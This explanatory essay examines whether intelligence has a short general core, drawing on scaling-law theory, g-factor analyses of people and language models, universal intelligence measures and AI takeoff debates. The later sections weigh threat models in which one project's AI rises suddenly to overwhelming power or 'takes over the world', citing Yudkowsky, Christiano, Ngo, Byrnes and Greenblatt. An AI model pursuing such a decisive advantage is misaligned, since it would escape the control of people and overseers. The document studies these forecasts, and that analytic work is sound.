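TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Astra did far better with the adapter and no extra reasoning than with the Standard harness and maximum reasoning. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports a similar gain for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, whose score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent once the software retained the model's reasoning and summarised old moves. Before that, the model had to work out each game afresh after every action.

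The adapter supplied a general-purpose memory, which the model filled. It contains no rules or solutions for any game, so it didn't add the specific content that Hanson has in mind. This fits Karpathy's idea that some of what a mind needs can be outside its parameters. The result is weaker evidence about size, because OpenAI hasn't published Astra's parameter count. OpenAI also trains its models to work with retained reasoning, so the Standard harness arguably removed part of the system and the adapter restored it. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra has general intelligence, because the games are predictable and have fixed goals, unlike most of the real world.

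### A very long list of skills

Perhaps there is no core to extract. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu et al., 2023) proposes that everything a network knows or can do consists of separate pieces, called quanta, which might be facts, rules of grammar or steps in arithmetic. The network learns the most frequently useful pieces first, and a larger network has room for more of them.

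Learning in separate pieces would explain why average error falls along a smooth curve as networks grow, even though particular abilities sometimes appear abruptly. Suppose the share of cases that need the kth most useful piece is proportional to k^−(1+α), where α is positive. If a network has learned the first n pieces, the share of cases that need a missing one is the sum of the shares from n + 1 onwards, which for large n is close to a constant times n^−α. If every missing piece adds about the same error in the cases that need it, the avoidable error also shrinks as n^−α, which is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales. The curve would look smooth because each piece changes the total error very little, even if the network learns it suddenly.

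The value of α makes an enormous difference to how many pieces a capable system needs.

| Pieces learned | Cases needing a missing piece, α = 1 | Cases needing a missing piece, α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.8% | 75% |
| 1,000 | 0.06% | 47% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00006% | 24% |

If α is 1, ten pieces cover nearly all cases, and Yudkowsky's guess of about ten insights looks reasonable. If α is 0.1, a million pieces still leave a quarter of cases uncovered, which is closer to Hanson's view. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI found that language models' error fell as a power of model size, with an exponent of about 0.08.

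Michaud and colleagues confirmed the predicted curve on artificial tasks. In real language models, they grouped predictions that depended on the parameters in similar ways and treated each group as a skill. They report tentatively that the frequencies of these groups roughly followed the expected pattern.

Smooth curves alone are weak evidence for separate skills, because other theories predict them too. *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (2024) lists several, including one that derives the curve from the geometry of the data. According to *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), the separate-skills model predicts the effect of network size well but usually underestimates how fast error falls during training. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) derives a similar distribution of subtasks from more basic assumptions, but suggests that networks learn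 them gradually and in parallel. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) found that networks developed useful internal features long before they suddenly mastered a task, so even an abrupt improvement may have a gradual cause.

Even if the model is right, it doesn't rule out a cognitive core, because it treats a museum's opening date and a method of proof as the same kind of piece. If the rare pieces are mostly dates and names, a small model can look them up and lose little. But if they are mostly methods, each useful for a few kinds of problem, a small model will lack them and may be unable to identify what to look up. Li's results suggest that large models use much of their extra space for rare facts, but he asked only about facts, so his results don't show how many rare methods the models also store.

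## Can intelligence be measured as one quantity?

Physical fitness, like IQ, can combine many abilities into one number. People who run fast also tend to swim well and do more sit-ups, so a gym could test all three and give each member a fitness score. Chollet makes this comparison in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) and points out that fitness depends on many connected factors. So a single score for intelligence would not show that intelligence has a short description. Failing to find such a score wouldn't show that the description must be long either, since one short learning algorithm can produce very different skills from different data.

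### Why forecasts need a scale

Forecasters often say that machine intelligence will double or explode. Such claims require more than a ranking of machines from worse to better. Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, compares the problem to measuring temperature. Degrees Celsius are equal steps in temperature, so it makes sense to say that warming has sped up. But zero on that scale is arbitrary, so 20 °C is not twice as hot as 10 °C. Measured from absolute zero, it is only 3.5 per cent hotter.

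Lewis argues that measures of AI support a rough ranking and little else. Someone who scores six out of ten on a maths test is probably better at maths than someone who scores four, but not 50 per cent better. Two popular measures of AI progress also show very different trends. The research group METR estimates how long a task, measured by the time it takes a human, a model can complete with a 50 per cent success rate. That length has grown exponentially, while an index from Epoch AI has risen in something closer to a straight line. If METR's figure measured ability directly, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be larger than all the progress before it.

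In his 2022 debate with Aaronson, Pinker similarly objected to comparing "exponential increase in intelligence" with the exponential spread of a disease. Epidemiologists can count infected people, but nobody has a unit of intelligence to count. Forecasters can avoid this problem by predicting something countable, such as how much software a machine writes in a day. The problem remains for growth models with a single variable for ability, because their results depend on what one unit of that variable means.

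### A score across every possible environment

Legg and Hutter, in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), proposed a scale that would apply to any agent, whether human, animal or machine. They define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and write it as

Υ(π) = Σ_{μ ∈ E} 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ).

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment, which might be a maze, a game or a stock market. E is the set of all environments that a program can simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment. K(μ) is the environment's description length, so simple environments count for more, as simple programs do in Solomonoff's method.

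Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, would score very low because chess is only one environment with a small weight, and Deep Blue would fail in nearly all the others, including trivial ones. A program that merely recorded which actions had been rewarded would score higher. Legg and Hutter are unsure how well a person would do, because so much of the human brain is specialised for processing information from the senses.

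This scale has a true zero, so "twice as intelligent" has a definite meaning on it. But that isn't the meaning forecasters have in mind, because every score is below 1. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, mention that it would be natural to set the weights so that an agent acting at random scores one half. Nothing could then be twice as intelligent as a random agent, and no intelligence explosion could appear on the scale.

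The most serious objection concerns the reference machine, the programming language in which K measures description length. Leike and Hutter construct a reference machine that puts 99.9 per cent of the weight on a single environment. In that environment, the agent's first action leads either to heaven, where the reward is always 1, or to hell, where it is always 0. An agent that happens to choose the right first action scores more than 0.999, and any other agent scores less than 0.001. They prove that some machine of this kind gives AIXI, the ideal agent, a score below 0.001, whichever action it would take first. They also prove that on some reference machines an agent that does nothing scores almost as high as any agent could.

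The rigged machine doesn't have to be very different from an ordinary one. It divides the weight of every other environment by 1,000, the same as making each program about ten bits longer. Solomonoff's method makes at most ten extra errors as a result, but an agent that picks hell can never recover.

Leike and Hutter consider such machines unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. Legg and Hutter had already acknowledged that changing the machine can change which of two agents scores higher, though they expected the effect to be small for highly intelligent agents and simple machines. The effect may be small for the agents people are likely to build, but the formula still depends on a judgement about which environments matter, and it doesn't supply that judgement.

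### Efficiency instead of skill

Chollet thinks intelligence should be measured over the tasks that matter to people, and that it is a mistake to look for a scale that covers all possible environments. He would measure how efficiently a system acquires new skills, not how many it already has. If two systems start with the same knowledge and practise an unfamiliar task for the same time, the one that ends up better at it is more intelligent.

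His reason is that developers can make a system more skilled without making it more intelligent. They can write the solution into the program, as engineers did with Deep Blue, or they can add training data. Even a program that looks up the most similar situation it has seen and repeats what worked there could master any video game, given enough recorded examples. OpenAI's program for the game Dota 2 trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top players, but within days members of the public found reliable ways to defeat it. It could also play with only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters.

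In simplified form, a system's score for learning a task is

generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience).

Generalisation difficulty is how far the test goes beyond what the system practised on. Priors are what it knew about the task at the start, and experience is the information it received while learning. The full formula also accounts for the skill level the system reached and averages over many tasks.

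Chollet wants tests to assume only the knowledge that people are born with. He takes his list from a theory in developmental psychology called Core Knowledge, which has four parts:

- Objects hold together, continue to exist when out of sight, and affect each other only by contact.
- Some things are agents that pursue goals.
- Small numbers can be compared, added and subtracted.
- Space has distances, directions, and an inside and outside.

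A fair test can't use words, arrows or pictures of cats, because people have to learn what those mean. Chollet counts inborn strategies for learning as part of intelligence itself rather than as priors, although he admits that the boundary between a strategy and a piece of knowledge is partly a matter of choice. Hanson and Yudkowsky had the same problem when they tried to separate architecture from content.

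The measure is hard to apply to language models. Suppose a model learns a new puzzle from two examples. If the system under test is the trained model, its experience is two examples, but its priors include much of what it learned from trillions of words. If the system is the training program, its priors are small and its experience is enormous. Either way, the denominator is very large, unless the tester can show that almost none of the training text was relevant to the puzzle. Outsiders can't check this when the training data is private.

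### How to reduce a table of scores to one number

Psychologists take the more practical approach of giving people many tests and looking for patterns in the scores. Here are some invented results for four students.

| Student | Vocabulary | Arithmetic | Shape puzzles | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Ben | 64 | 48 | 48 | 53.3 |
| Carl | 48 | 64 | 48 | 53.3 |
| Dora | 48 | 48 | 64 | 53.3 |

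Each test has an average score of 60. The total variation, measured as the sum of every score's squared distance from 60, is 2,112. Replacing each student's three scores with that student's average reduces the sum to 1,600, so one number per student preserves 1,600/2,112, or about 76 per cent, of the variation.

Principal component analysis finds the weighted average of the tests that preserves as much of the variation as possible, which is called the first component. In this table the best weights happen to be equal. Factor analysis is a close relative that tries to explain only the variation the tests share. If every pair of k tests has the same correlation r, the first component accounts for a share of

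(1 + (k − 1)r) / k.

The correlation between any two tests in the table is 0.64, so the share is (1 + 2 × 0.64)/3, which again is 76 per cent. If the tests were unrelated, the share would be a third.

Even a figure as high as 76 per cent leaves room for a lot of specialisation. Ada does seem to have a general ability, but Ben, Carl and Dora have identical averages although each is good at something different.

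### What the common factor in people shows

When psychologists apply these methods to real test scores, the first component typically accounts for 40 to 60 per cent of the variation. Charles Spearman identified this common factor in 1904 and called it g, for general intelligence. Krakauer (2026) reports in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that the pattern holds across many populations, and that the factors from different sets of tests correlate almost perfectly (above 0.95). Scores on g also help predict how well people do at school and at work.

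Psychologists disagree about what causes g. Spearman thought it was a kind of mental energy, and others have identified it with the speed or efficiency of the brain. In 1916 Godfrey Thomson pointed out that g doesn't need a single cause. If a mind has 1,000 independent parts and each test draws on a random 500 of them, any two tests share about 250 parts, so their scores have a correlation of about 0.5. With ten such tests, the first component would account for 55 per cent of the variation, which is in the middle of the range for people. Hanson's picture of a mind with a great many parts is therefore compatible with a strong g.

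Pinker defends g as a measure of how people differ but thinks it is irrelevant to AI. In his second exchange with Aaronson, he compared it to a magazine's overall rating for a car. Cars with better engines tend to have better sound systems too, but that doesn't explain how an engine works. He added that IQ tests include remembering strings of digits, and that since the 1970s a few lines of code have been able to do this far better than any person. A good memory for digits is a sign of broader ability in people but not in computers.

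The g factor also can't settle whether the brain has a short general method, because the statistics behind it describe only how people differ and leave out anything that everyone has. Having two legs is essential for running, but it explains none of the difference between healthy runners. If everyone's cortex used the same simple and powerful learning algorithm, that algorithm would contribute nothing to g.

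### One factor in AI models

Researchers have repeated this kind of analysis with AI models in place of people and benchmarks in place of IQ tests. Burnell and colleagues, in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), found three factors among 29 models, which they called comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. The openly available models BLOOM and GPT-NeoX were the best at language modelling but mediocre at the other two. Later studies with many more models mostly found one dominant factor. Ilić and Gignac, in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), estimated that this factor accounted for 66 per cent of the variation across 12 tests. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) put the figure at 75 per cent for 156 models on ten benchmarks.

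That last study attributes the result partly to a flaw in the benchmarks, since many of them seem to measure the same thing. The *ADELE technical blog* similarly attributes the conflicting numbers of factors to studies that don't meet the method's requirements, which include a set of tests covering most of the relevant abilities. For example, ten tests of school subjects can't reveal a separate ability to operate a browser.

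Krakauer looked at how the factor has changed over time. Among 19 models scored on the same five benchmarks, the first component accounted for 90 per cent of the variation. Much of this was because newer models are better at everything. After he removed the average improvement over time, the share fell to 77 per cent. He also analysed models from different periods separately, using four benchmarks.

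| Release date | Models | Share of the first component |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| After September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

Krakauer reads this as a sign that models are becoming more specialised, especially since companies began training them to reason at length. He acknowledges that four models are too few to establish a trend. Chance may be a simpler explanation. By late 2024 the best models were close to the maximum score on several of these benchmarks, and chance has more influence on the correlations when the differences between models are small. When he added models one by one to a single pool, the first component never fell below 90 per cent.

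His second piece of evidence for specialisation is that after he subtracts the common factor from the scores, seven of the ten remaining correlations are negative, and the average is −0.24. But the subtraction itself produces negative correlations. In the students' table, Ben's vocabulary score is 10.7 points above his own average, so his other scores must average below it. With five tests and equal weights, the remaining correlations would average about −0.25 even if the leftover scores were pure noise. The individual pairs are more informative. Competition mathematics and graduate-level science are still positively correlated after the subtraction, as are school arithmetic and programming.

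### What remains after the first component

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, did a similar analysis with newer and more varied benchmarks in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*. The first component accounts for only about half of the variation in scores. A second component is borderline statistically significant. Models that score high on it are good at operating computers and completing office tasks, but relatively weak at interpreting images and at very hard mathematics. The five highest-scoring models on this component were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, including GPT-5.

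Epoch AI describes two worlds that could produce such results. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability determines how well a model does on very different tasks, so developers who improve it improve everything. In the "contingent" world, developers have to work on each ability separately, but the scores still rise together because customers want all of them. The second component is slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's concentration on programming and computer use did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

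The difference matters for forecasts because progress in the contingent world would depend on companies paying for every improvement. It could still be fast and broad, but it would slow if the money ran out. To tell the two cases apart, Epoch AI suggests finding an unusual benchmark that nobody has trained for and checking whether it follows the common factor. Outsiders rarely know what a model was trained on, so it is hard to tell which benchmarks qualify.

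The correlations alone can't distinguish the two possibilities, because models' scores have common causes that people's scores don't. A company with more computing power usually trains on more text, which contains more chemistry and also more law. Its model will improve at both even if learning one doesn't help with the other. Different companies also train on many of the same web pages and aim for the same benchmarks. Testing whether training in one subject improves performance in another would be more convincing.

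### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI combines dozens of benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index or ECI. No single benchmark covers the whole history of language models, since old ones become too easy and new ones start out too hard. The index connects them through models that took more than one, using the formula

score = σ(α(C − D)).

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 100 per cent. When α is 1, a model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50 per cent, a model one unit below scores 27 per cent, and a model two units above scores 88 per cent. A computer finds the values of C, D and α that best fit the known scores.

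The units of Epoch AI's capability scale are a convention. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, but GPT-5 scored 2.7 on an earlier version of the scale. The current scores therefore don't mean that GPT-5 is 15 per cent more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A highly specialised model may also score low despite being excellent in its own field.

Lewis doubts that even the differences between values mean much, because they depend on the S-shaped curve that Epoch AI chose. Other curves fit about as well but would space models slightly differently. He considers this a minor problem and worries more about how people create benchmarks. They choose questions that separate the current best models, so the tests change with the models. If each new test covers a narrower range of ability than the last, slowing progress could look steady. The formula can detect this only if every benchmark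 follows a curve of the same shape, which is doubtful. He warns that the acceleration in 2024, which appears in both the index and METR's figures, could come from a flaw the two measures share.

The index is still useful for checking whether models are improving across the board. It is much weaker evidence that they are improving twice as fast as before, and no evidence that one model is twice as intelligent as another.

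### Are people general?

In December 2025, Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis publicly disagreed about whether human intelligence is general. LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, said that general intelligence does not exist and that people are highly specialised. In his view, they seem general to themselves because they can't imagine most of the problems they can't solve. Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, answered that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some extent, but argued that the brain can in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He pointed to inventions such as chess and airliners as evidence.

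LeCun replied that they disagreed mainly about vocabulary. He agreed that a trained person with unlimited pens and paper could carry out any computation, but said that people would be hopelessly inefficient at most computations. In 2026 he, Judah Goldfeder and two others published *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, which argues that researchers should stop aiming for human-level generality and should judge systems by how quickly they can learn to exceed people at tasks that matter.

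There is good evidence that people are specialised. Chollet notes that people are good at finding a short route through a small number of points on a map, a task similar to ordinary navigation. When asked for the longest route instead, they do worse than the very simple rule of always going to the farthest remaining point. They can pack shapes in two dimensions and manage in three, but are practically helpless in four.

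Neither position implies much about the future of AI. LeCun's claim concerns the space of all possible problems, most of which nobody cares about. A machine could be as narrow as a person in that sense and still learn every human profession. Hassabis appeals to what a brain could learn with unlimited time, but such learning could be too slow to be useful, like a short program that takes billions of years to run. The practical question is how many important tasks one system can learn with reasonable time and resources. LeCun tries to answer it by proposing to measure how quickly a system adapts.

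### Uneven ability

Current models' abilities are much more uneven than people's. A person who could solve research problems in mathematics could almost certainly follow what happens in a short video, but a model's rank on one task predicts its rank on the other less well. Krakauer found a correlation of only 0.04 between scores on a programming benchmark and a difficult test of general knowledge, though the number of models was small.

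In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor use this unevenness to argue that a single scale can't usefully measure AI progress or compare the intelligence of people and machines. They suggest asking how much power a system has to change its surroundings. They also warn that passing an exam doesn't show that a model can do a job. GPT-4 passed the American bar exam, but lawyers don't spend their days answering exam questions. They expect AI to take decades to spread through the economy, because organisations have to discover where it is reliable and reorganise their work around it.

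An average success rate can mislead an employer. Suppose a job has ten steps, all of which have to succeed. If failures are independent, a system that completes each step 90.1 per cent of the time will finish the job about 35 per cent of the time. A system that completes nine of the steps 99 per cent of the time and the last one only 10 per cent of the time has the same average, but it will finish the job only about 9 per cent of the time.

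This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's warning about benchmarks more than their forecast of slow change. If developers raise the success rate of the second system's one weak step to 99 per cent, matching the other steps, its average rises by less than nine points, but its chance of finishing the job rises from 9 to 90 per cent. Uneven ability can therefore delay the use of AI in a job for years and then lead to its sudden adoption, even while the average improves smoothly.

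## Would a short general method mean a sudden jump in power?

A company could discover a short general method of intelligence and gain no lasting lead from it. Its AI might improve only slowly, or competitors might have the same method within weeks. For the discovery to make one project suddenly far more powerful than everyone else, four things have to be true:

1. The method exists and nobody has found it yet.
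2. One project finds it well before the others.
3. The ability of that project's AI rises steeply once the method works.
4. Rivals can't copy or rediscover the method before the rise is over.

Evidence that intelligence is simple mainly supports the claim that a short general method exists. It also gives some support to a steep rise in power, because a project with the method would not have to build thousands of skills separately, though its AI would still need time, experience and computing power to learn them. It provides little evidence about which project would find the method first, since a short idea may occur to one small team and also to another.

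A simple method would make a lead in AI harder to keep, because rivals could easily copy it. A program of a few thousand lines fits in an email, and an engineer who changes jobs can bring a one-page idea to the new employer. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes cites wheels on suitcases as a valuable idea that people overlooked for years. Any luggage maker could copy it after seeing a wheeled suitcase. The Soviet Union, with help from spies, tested an atomic bomb four years after the United States did, even though it had to build factories to make the fuel. An AI rival that already owned enough chips would need only the idea, so it could catch up faster.

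An AI's lead depends on how long its rise takes compared with how long rivals take to copy it. A rival that needs two months to copy the AI is too late if the AI goes from unimpressive to overwhelming in two weeks, but many rivals will have time to copy it if the rise takes two years.

In *What are reasonable AI fears* (2023), Hanson calls three things rare: very large single advances, technologies that improve abilities broadly, and powerful technologies that one project keeps secret for long. Suppose each describes one technology in ten and they are independent. Then only one technology in 1,000 has all three features. A reader replied that the first two probably go together, since an ability to improve oneself would be broad and would also produce fast progress. If half of all broadly useful technologies arrive in one large step, the figure rises to one in 200. A general method of intelligence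 would be broadly useful by definition, so on these invented numbers it has a one in 20 chance of having all three features. Most of the remaining doubt is about whether one project could keep the method secret, which is harder if the method is short.

### Humans and chimpanzees

The usual evidence for a steep rise is that humans became far more powerful than chimpanzees after a small biological change. According to New Zealand Geographic's *Upright Citizens*, people share nearly 99 per cent of their DNA with chimpanzees. The two lines separated only a few million years ago, and a human brain is about three times as large as a chimpanzee's. A few hundred thousand chimpanzees live wild in Africa, while eight billion people live almost everywhere, and a few have visited the Moon.

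A difference of 1 per cent is about 30 million letters of DNA, and roughly half of those changes happened on the human side. If a tenth of the genome does something and the changes fall evenly, about 1.5 million of them affect working DNA. A list of which letters changed, and to what, would take up about 2 megabytes. This figure is rough. Natural selection removes many changes to working DNA, which would shorten the list, but the 1 per cent leaves out inserted, deleted and duplicated stretches, which would lengthen it. Many of the changes concern skin, digestion or disease rather than the brain. Whatever turned an ape's mind into a human one can therefore be described fairly briefly, though 2 megabytes is enough to describe thousands of small parts.

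Yudkowsky thinks this comparison is evidence about how minds work. In a written discussion with Christiano in 2021, he argued that brains selected for chipping handaxes and outwitting rivals could later build nuclear power plants, so a small change to a design can add many abilities at once. He added that chimpanzees have perhaps 95 per cent of the human brain's design but far less than 10 per cent of the human effect on the world. If AI is similar, a system that almost has the crucial design might achieve very little.

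The anthropologist Joseph Henrich attributes human success mostly to culture. In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), he argues that people are not especially good at solving problems alone and depend on tools and habits that earlier generations improved bit by bit. One of his examples is the explorers Burke and Wills, who starved in the Australian interior in 1861 even though their brains were as large as anyone's. They ate a local fern called nardoo without preparing it as the local Aboriginal people did, and unprepared nardoo damages the body.

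Henrich also relies on a 2007 experiment in which Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same tests to 105 children aged about two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans.

| | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical problems (space, quantity, cause and effect) | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Social problems (copying, communicating, reading intentions) | 74% | 36% | 33% |

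The largest gap was in learning a solution by watching someone else. Most children got full marks for this and most apes got none.

In 2012 Lewis Dean and colleagues tested whether groups could build on earlier discoveries. They used a puzzle box with three stages, each giving a better reward and requiring the solution to the one before. In five of eight groups of nursery children, at least two children reached the last stage. Only one of 33 chimpanzees did, after 30 hours with the box. The children who did best had received more instruction and copied others more.

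These experiments are good evidence that social learning separates young children from apes. They are weaker evidence that it is the only difference, because children of two and a half have most of their mental development ahead of them, while chimpanzees improve much less on physical problems after that age. Individual scientists have also made discoveries that nobody could have taught them. But the timing supports Henrich, because people with modern brains lived for a few hundred thousand years before anyone farmed, and their power over the world grew mostly in the last 12,000 years, with little genetic change.

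### Could AI have a similar threshold?

Even if culture explains the gap, there may still be a threshold. Richard Ngo's *Continuing the takeoffs debate* cites work by Lewis and Laland on how accurately animals copy each other. If each learner has a probability p of copying a skill correctly, the skill passes through an average of 1/(1 − p) individuals, including its inventor, before somebody gets it wrong. That is 10 individuals at 90 per cent accuracy, 20 at 95 per cent and 100 at 99 per cent. So a species whose copying improved slightly could start to accumulate inventions faster than it lost them.

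Language models have learned from human writing from the start, so AI has already passed this threshold. Pope, in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, rejects the analogy for a related reason. Nearly everything an animal learned was lost when it died, until culture let humans pass on a lot of their knowledge. AI developers already keep what training produces, so they have no equivalent loss to eliminate. His argument is persuasive for the step that humans took, but it doesn't rule out further ones. Scientists still die with many skills they never put into words, whereas a computer can copy a trained network exactly. Systems that could combine what a million copies had learned would have an advantage over human culture, perhaps as large as the one human culture had over apes.

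Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, offers a different answer to the comparison. He argues that evolution selected chimpanzees for surviving and reproducing as chimpanzees, not for doing science, accumulating culture or helping their distant descendants. An individual also gains little by passing knowledge on, even when the group benefits. Simple changes that would have made apes much better at technology could therefore go unused for millions of years. When the benefits of those abilities grew, evolution began to favour them and progress looked abrupt. AI developers, by contrast, try to make every system useful, so they should find such changes early and improve usefulness more steadily.

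Ngo divides this argument into two claims. He gives a 50 per cent chance that simple changes would have made chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, and a 30 per cent chance that people will continually pursue every simple and powerful change to their AI systems. If the claims are independent, the chance that both are true is 15 per cent. He calls these numbers very rough, and the exercise moved him only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff.

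He also considers why other animals lack advanced culture. He assigns a 45 per cent probability to Christiano's explanation, that evolution didn't directly select for it. He gives 40 per cent to the explanation that culture is not much use to an animal until its other mental skills are good enough, and 15 per cent to the explanation that culture is too complex to evolve without those skills. If either of the last two explanations is right, AI could also suddenly become much more useful, since one further skill might make its existing ones worth much more.

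A reader of Ngo's essay thought that simple changes were obviously available, since humans did evolve, and that the question was whether researchers would miss them. Ngo's example of researchers missing a simple change is the neglect of neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published their critical book *Perceptrons* in 1969. Developers may resemble evolution more than Christiano allows if they choose a goal that is easy to measure, such as predicting text, and hope that the abilities they want will come with it.

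An idea that researchers overlook may have a larger effect if they find it later, because computing power will have grown. Suppose an insight multiplies what AI can do with the available computing power by ten. It would add 90 units of capability to a system that had 10, and 9,000 to one that had 1,000. If the insight instead replaces a fixed amount of computing, a delay makes the jump relatively smaller. Ngo suspects, though he is very uncertain, that AI has moved from insights that replace computing towards insights that multiply its effect, as researchers have relied less on specialist knowledge.

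### How uneven are innovations?

Christiano and Hanson both point to the history of technology, where most progress comes in small steps. In *How Deviant Recent AI Progress Lumpiness*, Hanson (2018) admits exceptions, such as nuclear weapons and the origin of humans, but sees no sign that AI research is one. He proposes a test using citations. Dividing each paper's citations by the average for its field and year gives nearly the same curve for most fields, a lognormal distribution in which most papers have few citations and a small number have very many. He expects a field with unusually large breakthroughs to have an unusually uneven curve, and he predicted that recent machine learning would look like other fields.

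The spread of the logarithms, σ, measures how uneven such a curve is. The largest 1 per cent of innovations account for about 9 per cent of the total value if σ is 1, and about 75 per cent if σ is 3. Hanson is in effect claiming that AI has an ordinary σ. He admits that his test would miss unusually large breakthroughs if citations depend only on a paper's rank within its field.

Hanson does not think that AlphaGo Zero, the program that taught itself Go, should change anyone's estimate much, just as one large earthquake shouldn't change a seismologist's estimate of how earthquake sizes vary. People discuss AlphaGo Zero because it stood out among many innovations, and a calculation shows that the largest of many is weak evidence about σ. Among 1,000 innovations, at least one would be at least 20 times the median size about 75 per cent of the time if σ is 1, and almost always if σ is 3. If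 someone picked a single innovation at random and it was that large, that would strongly favour a high σ, because the chance of this is about 0.14 per cent if σ is 1 and 16 per cent if σ is 3. Hanson accepts that two large innovations in a row would be stronger evidence. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, may be a second one, but it gave no single company a sudden lead.

One reader of Hanson's post gave the atomic bomb as a counterexample. Many small improvements each added nothing to explosive power, because no device worked yet. Together, they produced an explosion equal to about 22,000 tonnes of TNT.

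### Does a weaker version come first?

Christiano expects AI to be more like most other technologies than like the atomic bomb. A slightly worse version of something is usually easier to make, so somebody will probably make it first. An AI slightly worse than an incredibly powerful one would already transform the economy. He also argues that if a project could raise enough money to train an AI that takes over the world, then six months earlier someone could have raised half as much for an AI that earned enormous profits.

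Christiano defines a slow takeoff as one in which the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 per cent a year. At 3 per cent, roughly the recent rate, doubling takes more than 23 years. Even a slow takeoff would be much faster than any growth economists have recorded for the world as a whole.

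Yudkowsky answered in 2021 that there is nearly always an earlier version of a technology, but it often has almost no effect. He noted that no digital currency before Bitcoin had used 95 per cent of Bitcoin's ideas and carried 10 per cent as many transactions. He also thought that regulations and slow institutions would keep weaker AI from changing the economy much. For example, a machine that designs a vaccine in an hour instead of a day saves little time if approval still takes months.

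That second point shows that economic output may be a poor way to detect whether abilities are rising, not that they will jump. A government or a rival company could notice a weaker AI in a laboratory and react to it long before it affected world output. Applied to abilities, Christiano's argument is convincing where people want the weaker version and can pay for it. It is less convincing where existing products already do everything the weaker version does, and do it better.

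### From unimpressive to superintelligent

Byrnes thinks a new kind of AI that learns as the brain does would be in that position, because it would have to compete with language models. He expects it to remain obscure until shortly before it becomes superintelligent. He guesses that getting from the first impressive results to superintelligence would take between zero and two years, and between zero and 30 person-years of research, which a team of 15 could do in two years. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, allows millions of person-years for the same progress. Byrnes does not think such a short time depends on AI improving itself, though self-improvement could shorten it further.

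His main reason is that most of the difficulty comes earlier. Language models get useful abilities quickly by imitating human text. A system that doesn't imitate has to work its way up to human-level understanding, and any flaw that could keep it from superintelligence would also stop it from doing impressive work. He compares this with AlphaZero, where it was hard to build a program that could teach itself to play like a skilled human, but the same program then became far better than any human with little extra work.

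He also argues that once such a system worked, developers could make it larger, run it faster and copy it. Its power would rise gradually only if some obstacle left it able to do impressive things but took hundreds of person-years to remove, and he can't think of one. If researchers did get stuck, they could look for the answer in about 100,000 existing papers on the brain.

Byrnes expects training to need little computing power, perhaps a thousandth of what GPT-4 used in 2022, or about 2 × 10²² operations. One commenter put the price of 3 × 10²³ operations at roughly $200,000 in 2025, so Byrnes's system would cost about $13,000. He estimates that tens of thousands of groups could then train one. His forecast of a single dominant project therefore relies almost entirely on speed. He thinks the leading group could delay by a few months at most, and only by keeping its algorithm very secret.

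Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, replied in the comments that there would be weaker versions of this method too. The first one might need 1,000 times as much computing power as the efficient one. At the commenter's price, that would cost about $13 million, which a large company could easily afford. So companies with big data centres would have impressive systems well before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming computer. If efficiency then doubled every six months, it would take five years to close the 1,000-fold gap.

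Greenblatt also doubts that a simple core leads to fast development. He thinks 30 pages could explain the core of modern language models, yet it took many years of research to make them as good as they are. Developers could also get useful results sooner by combining the new method with language models or training it on human examples.

Byrnes answered that imitation would get in the way, because someone who automatically repeated whatever she heard would understand less than someone who stopped to ask what it meant. Greenblatt replied that language models apply what they learn from imitation to new situations, and that developers only need to find some use for human examples, not copy how people learn.

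They also read the history of Go differently. Greenblatt points out that Go programs took years to pass through the range of human players. From one version of AlphaGo Zero, he estimates that improving by 5.5 standard deviations, from a skilled player to well beyond the best human, takes 30 to 300 times as much computation. For AI in general, he expects slower gains near the top of the human range, about 1.2 standard deviations for every tenfold increase in computation. At that rate, the same improvement would take nearly 40,000 times as much.

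Byrnes replied that language models correspond to the older Go programs and that his new method corresponds to AlphaGo. Greenblatt observed that language models would then be doing a large share of human work before the new method overtook them, which is a very different situation from a superintelligence surprising an unprepared world. Byrnes's analogy supports a fast final stage, but it makes a small team less likely to win, because its rivals would have very capable AI of their own.

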